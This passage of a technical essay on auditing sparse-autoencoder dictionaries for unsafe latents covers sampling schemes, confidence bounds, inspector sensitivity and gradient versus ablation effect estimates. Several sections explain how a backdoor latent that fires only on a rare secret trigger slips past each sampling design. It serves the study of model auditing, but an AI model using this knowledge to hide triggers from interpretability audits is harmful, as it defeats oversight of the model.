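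2. Allow a 2.5 percent chance of error for the main sample. With no flags, the upper bound on $ps$ is about $3.7/n$, or 0.123 percent.
3. Divide 0.123 by 0.60. The upper bound on prevalence is 0.205 percent, or about 24,600 latents.

The chance that either estimate is wrong is at most 5 percent, so the bound still holds with 95 percent confidence. Splitting the 5 percent unevenly can lower the bound. Allowing 1 percent for the sensitivity and 4 percent for the sample gives a bound of about 22,000. The auditor has to choose the split before seeing the data.

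The number of known latents matters a good deal, at least up to about 100:

| Known unsafe latents added | Caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on the list | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% | 42,400 | 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% | 24,600 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% | 22,000 | 83 |

The first 100 features take only a day's work, but finding them may be much harder because the auditor has to locate each one with a targeted search and confirm its effect.

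### Why known cases may be easier to spot

The known unsafe latents probably have stronger or more obvious effects than the undiscovered ones, since somebody managed to find them. Suppose half the unsafe latents on a list have obvious effects and half have subtle effects, and inspectors catch 90 percent of the obvious half and 20 percent of the subtle half. The true sensitivity is 55 percent. If all the known latents come from the obvious half, the auditor will measure 90 percent and report a bound of about 13,300 when it should be about 21,800.

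Medical and veterinary tests have the same problem. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* says that an antibody test for this cattle disease had a sensitivity of 83 percent under experimental conditions, but only 59 percent in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75 to 80 percent. Edwards and colleagues say that the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the Rogan–Gladen correction.

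Confirming the known latents with the same 20 prompts as the audit can also inflate the result, because every one will then produce visible harm on those prompts. The test would measure only how well inspectors read, and not how often the prompts fail to reveal an unsafe latent. Confirming them on separate prompts avoids this. The known latents may also keep the inspectors more alert. With 100 among 3,100, an unsafe latent comes up about once in every 31, whereas an inspector who never sees one may start to skim.

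An auditor can reduce the bias by collecting known latents from several sources, such as targeted prompts, random effect tests on other dictionaries, and copies of the model trained to misbehave. If the catch rate differs greatly between these groups, the lowest rate is the safest to use. Even that rate could be too high, so the auditor should publish the bound for several assumed catch rates, including some well below the lowest one measured.

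### Latents nobody can interpret

Some latents fire on text with no pattern that people can see. In the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, 292 of the 3,928 live latents fired on less than one token in a million. They report that almost none of the latents in groups that fire this rarely were interpretable, and suspect that these latents are a by-product of training the dictionary. At the same rate, a sample of 3,000 live latents would contain about 220 that fire this rarely.

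Such latents can still pass the effect test, which needs no description. But if 300 of the 3,000 remain unclear under the chosen criterion, the bound on the share that is unsafe or unknown is about 11 percent, or 1.3 million latents. Inspecting more latents to the same standard would barely lower this bound, because about a tenth of those would be unclear too.

Examining some of the unclear latents more closely would lower the bound further. Suppose the auditor picks 30 of the 300 at random, spends a full day on each and finds that all are safe. The auditor now has three estimates: the share of clear latents that are unsafe, the share of latents that are unclear, and the share of unclear latents that are unsafe. Splitting the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among them gives an overall bound of about 1.6 percent, or 190,000 latents. The extra work takes 240 hours, almost as long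 as the original audit, and the bound assumes that a day is enough to settle each case.

### What human ratings measure

No published experiment has measured inspectors' sensitivity to unsafe latents. The closest evidence is on whether people can interpret latents at all. In Bricken and colleagues' blind test, the median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The rater gave up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the tokens on which the latent fired strongly, 3 for how well it fitted the output words the latent makes more likely, and 3 for its specificity. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

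These ratings are encouraging about readability, but they can't be used in place of $s$. A latent for secrecy could score 14 whether or not it makes a model lie. The only rater was one of the paper's authors, so the test doesn't show how often two inspectors would agree. The test also covered only a very small, one-layer language model.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings of each of four latents with straightforward meanings. As with the Arabic latent, strong firings scored better than weak ones, which often involved related subjects. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transport infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues suggest that strength may reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept, but the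 dictionary or the interpretation could also be slightly wrong. An inspector who sees only strong firings can't tell which of these explanations is true.

### How researchers score automated descriptions

When there are millions of latents, researchers often have a language model write the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 about 49 text examples for each latent, ranging from text where it fired most strongly to random text. Claude 2 wrote a short description, then used it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token of 60 new examples. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

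They also tested whether the description predicted the latent's effect. Claude had to pick the output words the latent would make more likely from a list in which half the words were random. Its accuracy averaged 74 percent for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Newer methods need less compute. In "detection", a language model reads the description and picks out the passages on which the latent fires. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on those tokens.

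Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score for a latent's description means that the latent represents something the network learned. They trained dictionaries on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing, and scored descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary. In many settings, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models. When they replaced each input token with fresh random noise as a control, the scores fell almost to chance.

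Text has patterns, and a random network preserves some of them. A latent in such a network might fire on one particular word, which makes it easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few.

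Bricken and colleagues had seen part of this problem in their small model. The median automated score for predicting a latent's firing was higher for a randomised network than for the trained one, because the randomised network's dictionary had more single-word latents. Human ratings still favoured the trained network, as did the test on output words, where the randomised network scored no better than guessing. An auditor should therefore treat a high description score only as a sign that a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised network, which an auditor could do for any score used in the audit.

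### Whether a description covers everything

A description can fit every example the inspector sees and still be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues could measure whether the described concept was present when a latent fired, but found it hard to measure whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. They suspect that many latents represent something narrower than their displays suggest. For example, when Bricken and colleagues' Hebrew latent fires strongly, it is mostly on Hebrew, but its correlation with Hebrew script is only 0.55, perhaps partly because another latent handles some of the characters.

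A strict test would replace each latent's real firing with the firing predicted from its description, then measure how much worse the model performs. Bricken and colleagues estimated that testing 100,000 latents this way on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. At the same rate, testing 12 million latents on that passage would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Prices have fallen since, but a useful test would need many passages.

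More recent evidence suggests that descriptions are least reliable for latents that depend on the dictionary's random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared automated descriptions of stable latents, which reappear in nearly every training run, with those of unstable ones. Unstable latents received plausible descriptions but had lower detection scores. Many of them seemed to respond to fragments of words, so the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy from their descriptions alone.

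A latent described as "capital letters" could also fire on a rare trigger phrase, even if its detection score is high. The effect test might catch it, since turning the latent up doesn't require the trigger.

### Knockoff tests for false discoveries

An auditor looking for known unsafe latents might compare thousands of latents with labelled examples of lying, and some would match the labels by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits these false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents' firing data. The copies imitate the correlations between latents but provide no information about the labels beyond what the originals provide.

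A classifier then receives both the real latents and their knockoffs. For each latent, $W$ is the size of the weight the classifier gives the real version minus the size of the weight it gives the knockoff. If a latent has no real connection to the label, $W$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance. For a target false-discovery rate of 10 percent, the method uses the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

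$$\frac{1+\text{number of latents with } W\le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W\ge t}\le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents. For the formula to hold, at most 11 latents could have had equally strong negative values, since $(1+11)/129$ is about 9 percent.

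Enkhbayar overstates the result in concluding that about 75 percent of the latents examined were noise or spurious correlations. A latent for French cooking might be real but unrelated to whether a review is positive, and some relevant latents may have been too weak to select. The 10 percent limit also applies to the average over repeated experiments, and depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful match for latents that are zero most of the time.

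Knockoffs could help an auditor spend less time on false leads when collecting known unsafe latents, though each candidate would still need an effect test. They do not measure how many unsafe latents the inspectors miss. Enkhbayar's version also starts by keeping only the most active 1.6 percent of the dictionary's 32,768 latents, so it would probably never test a latent that fires only on a rare trigger.

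## Weighting the sample by how often features fire

The invented audit's equal-chance sample gives every latent a one in 4,000 chance of selection, whether it fires on every tenth token or once in a billion tokens. An unsafe latent that fires on every tenth token would be active in nearly every sentence the model reads or writes, but the audit would almost certainly miss it. An auditor who wants to know how often unsafe latents are active can give frequent latents a higher chance of selection.

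### DeepMind's argument about interpretability scores

The argument for weighting by frequency comes from Smith and colleagues, who applied it to interpretability scores. Researchers usually score a dictionary by averaging its latents' description scores, counting each latent once. Smith and colleagues object that an unreadable latent is a bigger problem if it fires often, because someone who runs the model on an ordinary prompt and looks at the active latents will mostly see frequent ones. They therefore recommend also reporting an average in which each latent's score is weighted by its firing rate.

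Their extreme example is a dictionary in which nearly every latent responds to a single bigram, a specific pair of adjacent tokens, and a small number of other latents alone reconstruct the activations. Suppose the dictionary has 1 million latents, including 2,000 that reconstruct the activations. The bigram latents are easy to describe and score 0.9, while the reconstructing latents score 0.1. The plain average is about 0.90. But if one bigram latent and 1,000 reconstructing latents fire on a typical token, the frequency-weighted average is about 0.10.

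Weighting also changed the results for real dictionaries. Smith and colleagues compared several types trained on Gemma 2 9B and found no clear pattern in the unweighted averages. With frequency weighting, nearly all types became less interpretable as more latents fired per token. Some variants of one type instead became more interpretable once many latents were firing, which the team could not explain.

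Smith and colleagues did not apply the argument to safety. Applying it there means assuming that an unsafe latent matters more the more often it fires. That assumption is reasonable for a latent that makes the model flatter its users a little in every reply, but bad for one that fires once and makes the model sabotage a power station.

### The firing-weighted share

Let $f_i$ be the firing rate of latent $i$ on a stated body of text, and let $u_i$ be 1 if the latent is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The firing-weighted share is

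$$W = \frac{\sum_i f_i u_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The numerator is the average number of unsafe latents active on a token, and the denominator is the average number of all latents active on a token, which is 100 in the invented audit. For example, a dictionary might have 100 latents, one that fires on one token in 10 and 99 that each fire on one token in 1,000. If exactly one latent is unsafe, prevalence is 1 percent, but the firing-weighted share is about 50 percent if that latent is the frequent one and 0.5 percent if it is one of the rare ones.

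This measure avoids some of the problems with choosing a list. Dead latents have a firing rate of zero on the reference text, so including them doesn't change the result. Feature splitting also matters less. If an unsafe latent that fires on one token in 1,000 splits into 50 narrower ones that never fire together, they count as 50 unsafe latents instead of one toward prevalence, but their combined firing rate is still one in 1,000.

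Weighting by firing frequency should also make the result depend less on the dictionary's random seed. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, 64 of the 16,384 latents fired on each token, so the average latent fired on about 0.39 percent of tokens. Unstable latents, which almost never reappeared with a different seed, fired on an average of 0.18 percent. A draw weighted by firing frequency would therefore pick an unstable latent about half as often as a draw that gives every latent an equal chance.

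### Drawing from the firings

To estimate the firing-weighted share, the auditor samples from all the firings in the reference text. Each firing is a pair consisting of a token and a latent active on it. A billion tokens with 100 active latents each contain 100 billion firings. The procedure is:

1. Run the model and the dictionary over the text, and count how many times each latent fires.
2. Number the firings from 1 to 100 billion, giving each latent a block of numbers as long as its count.
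3. Pick 3,000 numbers at random, allowing repeats, and find the latent that each number belongs to.
4. Inspect those latents and record the share of draws that landed on an unsafe one.

The computer needs to store only the 12 million counts, not every firing. If several draws pick the same latent, the auditor judges it once and applies the verdict to all of them, which can save time. For example, if 100 latents each fired on 20 percent of tokens, they would receive about 600 of the 3,000 draws, and the auditor would have about 2,500 latents to inspect instead of 3,000.

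A tempting shortcut is to pick a token at random and then pick one of the latents active on it. This gives the wrong weights unless every token has the same number of active latents. For a text of $T$ tokens, let $a_{ti}$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $k_t$ be the number of latents active on that token. The chance of picking latent $i$ is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_t a_{ti}}{\sum_t k_t}}_{\text{drawing a firing}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{a_{ti}}{k_t}}_{\text{drawing a token first}}$$

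In the second expression, a firing counts for less on a token with many active latents, because each one is less likely to be drawn. Suppose half the tokens have 50 active latents and half have 150, so the average is still 100. A firing on a token with 50 is three times as likely to be drawn as a firing on a token with 150. If unsafe latents fire only on the tokens with 150, a clean sample of 3,000 appears to give a bound of 0.1 percent, but the correct bound is 0.15 percent.

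The shortcut of drawing a token first gives the right weights for Gerasimov and colleagues' main dictionaries, which are TopK and so have the same number of active latents on every token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models in which a latent fires whenever it passes its own threshold. Training pushes the number of active latents towards a target, but the number still varies between tokens. For dictionaries like these, the auditor can correct the shortcut by choosing tokens with probability proportional to $k_t$.

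### What a clean sample allows

If none of the 3,000 draws is an unsafe latent, the rule of three implies that unsafe latents account for at most 0.1 percent of firings. At 100 firings per token, that allows up to one unsafe firing every ten tokens, or 50 in a 500-token reply. These might come from one latent that fires on one token in ten, or from 100 latents that each fire on one token in 1,000. If the inspectors recognise only 60 percent of unsafe latents, weighted by firing rate, the bound rises to one unsafe firing every six tokens.

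Lowering the bound to one unsafe firing per 1,000 tokens would take about 300,000 clean draws, or up to 25,000 hours of inspection. Repeated draws of the same feature would reduce the work by an amount that depends on how concentrated the firings are.

The number of active latents is partly the developer's choice. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries with targets ranging from 10 to 150 active latents per token. With 10 active latents, a bound of 0.1 percent allows one unsafe firing every 100 tokens, and with 150 it allows about one every seven tokens. The auditor should therefore publish the allowed number of unsafe firings per token next to the percentage.

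The firing-weighted share also doesn't measure how often a model acts harmfully. The effect test holds a latent at its highest value. Most of an unsafe latent's firings will be weaker than that and may do nothing noticeable, but the share counts them all equally. A model with one unsafe firing every ten tokens could be manipulating people constantly or not at all.

### Rare latents almost never enter the sample

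Giving frequent latents a higher chance of selection leaves rare ones with a lower chance. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens accounts for one in 100 billion firings. The chance that 3,000 draws include it is about 3 in 100 million, compared with one in 4,000 in an equal-chance sample of the same size. The two methods give a latent the same chance only if it fires at the average rate, which is one token in 120,000.

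| Latent's firing rate | Chance that 3,000 firing-weighted draws include it | Unsafe latents at that rate that a clean sample allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 tokens | 95% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 in 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 100 million | All 12 million |

The last column assumes that all the unsafe latents have the same firing rate. If they fire at the average rate, the limit is 12,000, as in the equal-chance audit. If they fire much less often, there is effectively no limit. Suppose 6 million latents, half the dictionary, are unsafe and each fires on one token in 100 million. Together they make up 0.06 percent of firings, so a firing-weighted sample of 3,000 would include none of them about 17 percent of the time. An equal-chance sample of the same size would include about 1,500.

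A latent that responds to a backdoor trigger could easily be this rare. If it never fires on the reference text, no number of draws will select it. Its low firing rate on ordinary text would not make it safe, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message.

### Estimating how many latents are unsafe

When some items have a higher chance of selection than others, survey statisticians can still estimate a total by giving each sampled item a weight of one over its chance of being included. If an item had a 25 percent chance of inclusion, it counts as four. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method in 1952. For the number of unsafe latents, $K$, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

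$$\hat K = \sum_{i\ \text{in sample}} \frac{u_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \pi_i = 1-\left(1-\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\right)^n$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that at least one of $n$ draws picks latent $i$, and the sum counts each latent once, even if it was drawn several times. An unsafe latent that fires on one token in 10 has a weight of about 1.05, because the sample would nearly always include it. One that fires on one token in 1,000 has a weight of about 34, because the draws probably missed many others like it.

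The method breaks down for very rare latents. One that fires once in a billion tokens has a weight of about 33 million, nearly three times the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary contains exactly one unsafe latent and it fires this rarely, the estimate will almost always be zero and very occasionally 33 million. The average over infinitely many audits would be one, the correct count, but no auditor can use an estimate like that. If the sample contains no unsafe latents, the estimate is zero, whether the dictionary contains none or millions of very rare ones.

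An equal-chance sample is just as bad at bounding the firing-weighted share. The 12,000 unsafe latents that the original audit allows could be among those that fire most often. If each fired on one token in 120, they would account for all 100 firings per token. The equal-chance sample alone doesn't rule out even this absurd case. To limit both the number of unsafe latents and how often they fire, the auditor needs a separate sample for each or a design that combines both kinds of sampling.

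### The weights depend on the text

The weights depend on the text used to measure firing rates. Suppose an unsafe latent fires on one token in 10,000 of ordinary web pages but on one in 100 of agent logs, which are records of a model using tools to carry out long tasks. If 100 latents are active per token in both, 3,000 draws would have a 0.3 percent chance of including the unsafe latent when weighted by firing rates on the web pages, and a 26 percent chance when weighted by firing rates on the agent logs.

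Feature activations depend on a prompt's formatting as well as its subject. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied each of 1,000 prompts in six ways. Some variations changed the text around the request, such as by adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper, while others edited the request's punctuation or wording. They looked for latents whose activation repeatedly changed in the same direction. In all 27 dictionaries they tested, which covered eight language models, changes to the surrounding text produced larger recurring shifts than edits to the request itself.

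Mei and Ma then tested two linear classifiers that use latents to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The latents with the largest recurring shifts contributed about twice as much to changes in the classifiers' scores as the latents with the largest classifier weights. The study measures the size of these shifts but doesn't report firing rates, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how far the firing-weighted share would move. Its results still suggest that plain text is a poor substitute for text in the format the model receives in use.

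The examples that inspectors read have a similar problem when they come from too narrow a dataset. In April 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team described a latent that seemed to be about making bombs when its display drew on a narrow public dataset. When the team wrote more varied prompts, the latent fired at least as strongly on a username containing the word "bomb" and on a question about the word's slang meaning. It also usually fired more strongly when the prompt opened with the marker for a user's turn. An inspector relying on the original display could have misclassified the latent under a topic or role criterion.

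As with choosing the list, the reference text should resemble the model's actual use. If the developer can't share real conversations, a reasonable substitute is to take users' prompts from public datasets and have the model write the responses, as McDougall and colleagues did with the Gemma models to adapt their dictionaries to chat.

Pooling different kinds of text can hide a problem in the smallest. Suppose agent logs, which record the kind of work in which a model can do the most damage, make up 10 percent of the reference text, and every kind of text averages 100 active latents per token. If all the unsafe firings were in the agent logs, a pooled bound of 0.1 percent would still allow 1 percent of the firings in the logs to be unsafe, an average of one per token. If the auditor instead draws 3,000 firings from the agent logs alone and finds none unsafe, the bound for the logs is 0.1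 percent. The extra sample takes up to 250 hours, though inspectors can reuse their verdicts on latents they have already judged if the test settings stay the same.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Some latents fire so often that a firing-weighted sample draws them many times. One that fires on half of all tokens receives about 15 of the 3,000 draws. If inspectors can't judge it, they must count it as unsafe under the invented audit's rules, and this alone raises the upper bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.8 percent. Whether such latents mean anything therefore matters much more here than in an equal-chance sample, which would probably contain very few of them.

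Latents that fire very often arise partly from how developers train dictionaries. In many recent dictionaries, the sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of latents active per token. As Smith and colleagues explain, the penalty is therefore unaffected by how the firings are distributed among latents. One latent that fires on 10 percent of tokens adds the same penalty as ten latents that each fire on 1 percent. If a constantly active latent improves the reconstruction, training tends to keep it.

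Dense latents seem to reflect something in the model's activity and are unlikely to be just an accident of training, though researchers long suspected they were noise. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define dense latents as those that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. They took the dense latents of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions those latents covered from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect.

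Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others distinguish nouns, verbs and other meaningful words from words like "the". In the last layers, some promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token. These functions are relevant to almost any text, which explains why the latents fire so often. None of these functions sounds dangerous, but they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and most of their analysis covered one small model.

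Anthropic's team found something similar in the ten latents that fire most often in a related kind of dictionary with 30 million entries. They had plausible interpretations for six, many related to grammar or how text is split into tokens, such as commas and line breaks. The other four remained unclear.

One group of dense latents would be hard for any inspector to judge, because their meaning seems to depend on the passage. These latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one text, one member of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified such latents and asked a language model which member's examples the resulting text resembled. For the most reliable pairs, the judge was unsure 2 to 5 percent of the time when the examples came from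 the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent of the time when they came from other passages.

An effect test on 20 fixed prompts may not show whether a latent like this is safe. The latent might be harmless on all 20 and still push the model towards the worse of two plans in a conversation that discusses both. The auditor could test dense latents on many more prompts than the rest. With 100 latents firing per token, at most 1,000 latents can fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, so inspecting them all at the normal five minutes each would take at most about 83 hours.

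Developers can also train dictionaries without dense latents. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on high firing rates and eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. Sun and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this is an improvement, since the penalty may make a dictionary less likely to represent something real. Smith and colleagues, who had tried an earlier version of the penalty, worried that it might only split each frequent latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. If an unsafe latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens were split into eight that each fire on a different 5 percent, the eight together would contribute the same amount to the firing-weighted share, but inspectors would have to judge eight puzzling latents instead of one.

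## Weighting the sample by causal effect

A latent that fires once can change a model's output more than one that fires on almost every token. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Completing it requires connecting Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, the Lakers to California, and California to Sacramento. The Lakers and California latents ranked only 70th and 97th by strength of activation on the prompt, yet both were among the five with the largest effect on the answer. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows why an auditor might prefer to weight latents by their effect on the output instead of by how often they fire.

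### Measuring effect by removal or by gradient

The direct way to measure a latent's effect is ablation, which means removing the latent and rerunning the rest of the model. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the activations at token $t$, $z_{ti}$ the strength at which latent $i$ fires there, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the latent's direction. Let $m$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as the log probability of its reply. The ablation effect is

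$$A_{ti} = m(\mathbf{x}_t - z_{ti}\mathbf{d}_i) - m(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The subtraction takes out only this latent's contribution and leaves everything else as it was.

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every firing. With 100 latents active per token, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would need 100,000 runs. A cheaper method uses the gradient of $m$, written $\nabla m$, which gives the slope of $m$ as the activations move in each direction. Multiplying the slope by the size of the change gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

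$$G_{ti} = -z_{ti}\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla m(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

One ordinary run and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find gradients) give this estimate for all 100,000 firings. In Templeton and colleagues' case studies, the gradient estimates and ablation effects correlated at 0.8. On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten latents with the largest gradient estimates were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents.

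*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared the measures on four language models, using tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic. When an ablation changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change 91 to 97 percent of the time. Predictions based on the correlation between a latent's activity and the output were right only 17 to 35 percent of the time, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

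They also prove that data on natural text can't generally determine what an edit will do. Two networks could give the same output for every activation the text produces, yet respond differently when someone pushes the activations in a direction the text never does. An auditor therefore shouldn't substitute correlations for causal effects, however much text is available.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

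Using the gradient assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies two situations where this assumption makes an important component look unimportant.

In the first case, the network is on a flat part of a curve. Suppose a later part of the model uses the S-shaped logistic function to turn a sum into a probability. The sum is 6, of which the latent contributes 8, and the probability is 0.998. Removing the latent lowers the sum to −2 and the probability to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the curve is so flat at 6 that the gradient predicts a change of only −0.02. This happens in practice with attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens it uses. Kramár and colleagues reduce the error by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

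In the second case, a component has two effects that nearly cancel. A latent might raise $m$ by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results.

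*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the simple gradient was generally accurate for dictionary latents but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model. The paper improved the estimates by averaging the slope at ten points between the original value and the replacement. In the logistic example, this gives −0.83, much closer to the true −0.88.

The gradient also becomes unreliable when the edit is large. Guo and colleagues removed latents and also increased their activations. When they set a latent to its highest observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in nearly all cases. At five times that value, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount for most latents. An auditor can use the gradient to choose which latents to inspect, but shouldn't use it to declare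 a latent safe.

### The effect-weighted share

Let $e_i$ be the average size of latent $i$'s effect over a text of $T$ tokens, counting zero wherever the latent doesn't fire. The effect-weighted share is

$$V = \frac{\sum_i e_i u_i}{\sum_i e_i}, \qquad e_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t |A_{ti}|$$

with $u_i$ again 1 for an unsafe latent and 0 for a safe one. Taking absolute values prevents a latent that raises $m$ on some tokens and lowers it on others from appearing to have no effect.

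The draw works as it does for firings, except that each latent's block has a length equal to its total effect instead of its firing count. If none of 3,000 draws lands on an unsafe latent, unsafe latents account for at most 0.1 percent of the total effect, at 95 percent confidence.

Most of the weights would have to be estimated from gradients, because measuring them all by ablation would take about 100 million ablations for a million tokens of text. The bound then applies to the share of *estimated* effect. If the gradient estimates were ten times too low for every unsafe latent and correct for the rest, the bound on the share of actual effect would be about 1 percent.

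The auditor also has to calculate the effect on each token before averaging. Multiplying a latent's average strength by the model's average sensitivity to it is quicker, but can be badly wrong for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000 with strength 5, and the model's sensitivity to it is 2 on those tokens and zero on all others. The average effect is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The average strength is 0.005 and the average sensitivity is 0.002, so their product is 0.00001, which is 1,000 times too small. Guo and colleagues found that, for a substantial share of the latents they ablated, this shortcut missed more of the effect than it captured.

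### How financial auditors sample money

Financial auditors use the same kind of draw, called monetary-unit sampling, to look for errors in accounts. Each unit of money has an equal chance of selection, so a $1,000 invoice is four times as likely to enter the sample as a $250 one, as HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 individual dollars at random from invoices totaling $12 million, checks the invoice each one belongs to, and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the invoices are overstated by at most 0.1 percent, or $12,000, at 95 percent confidence.

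According to a National Academies report on statistics in auditing, the method assumes that every error is an overstatement and that no error is larger than the recorded amount. An invoice recorded at $10 that should have been $1 million breaks both assumptions. The auditor would almost never draw it, and its error could be far larger than the bound. Effect-weighted sampling of latents has the same weakness, because a latent's measured effect on the reference text doesn't limit the effect it might have on other text.

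AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* says that auditors usually exclude zero and negative balances from the sample and test them separately. Latents with no measured effect also need separate treatment, because a draw weighted by effect can never select them.

### A rare trigger still gets a tiny weight

A latent's average effect is its firing rate multiplied by its average effect per firing. Weighting by average effect therefore helps sample a rare but powerful latent only if its effect per firing is large enough to offset its low firing rate.

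Suppose one latent in the invented audit's dictionary fires on one token in a billion, when the model receives a secret trigger, and raises the log probability of the reply by 10, making the reply about 22,000 times more likely. Every other latent changes the log probability by 0.01 each time it fires. With 100 latents firing per token, the total effect is about 1 per token. The trigger latent contributes an average of 10 divided by a billion per token, or one part in 100 million of the total, so the chance that 3,000 draws include it is about 3 in 100,000.

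This is 1,000 times the chance under firing weights, but only about an eighth of the chance in an equal-chance sample. To reach the same chance as the average latent, the trigger latent would have to change the log probability by about 83. No realistic backdoor could do that, because it means multiplying or dividing a probability by more than 10³⁶.

An auditor could instead weight each latent by its average effect when it fires, and ignore how often that happens:

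| Weight | Chance that 3,000 draws include the trigger latent | What a clean sample bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every latent | 1 in 4,000 | Unsafe share of latents |
| Firing rate | 3 in 100 million | Unsafe share of firings |
| Average effect | 3 in 100,000 | Unsafe share of total effect on the text |
| Effect per firing | 22% | Unsafe share when each latent counts once, at its average effect per firing |

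With the last weight, the 12 million latents have a total weight of about 120,000, and a clean sample limits the unsafe latents to 0.1 percent of that, or 120. Twelve unsafe latents as powerful as the trigger latent would reach that limit, and so would 12,000 ordinary ones. The bound is useful to an auditor worried about a few powerful latents, but it doesn't measure how often they activate.

The effect of a latent that rarely fires is hard to measure. In a billion tokens of text, the trigger latent has a 37 percent chance of never firing, in which case it gets no weight. If it fires once, its weight depends on a single token.

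Forced activation partly avoids this. It sets each latent to its highest observed value while the model processes ordinary prompts, and measures how much the output changes. Doing this exactly for 12 million latents on 20 prompts would take 240 million runs, but gradients can estimate the effect of every latent, including inactive ones, with one backward pass per prompt. Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients this way to find latents that would have a significant effect if activated.

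A clean sample drawn with these weights bounds the unsafe latents' share of the total effect that latents could have on the output on those prompts. The weighting suits the invented audit well because the audit's criterion also turns latents up to their highest observed values. But a latent with no observed value still has no weight, and one that works only in combination with others may have no effect on an ordinary prompt. For example, a latent that signals "the password is correct" would have no effect on a prompt without the harmful instructions it unlocks.

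### Why single effects do not add up

Suppose two latents are active and either is enough to make a model give a dangerous answer. Removing both would stop the answer, but removing only one leaves it unchanged, so each has an ablation effect of zero and no chance of being sampled. If the answer instead needs both latents, removing either one stops it, so each has an ablation effect of 100 percent and the two add up to 200 percent.

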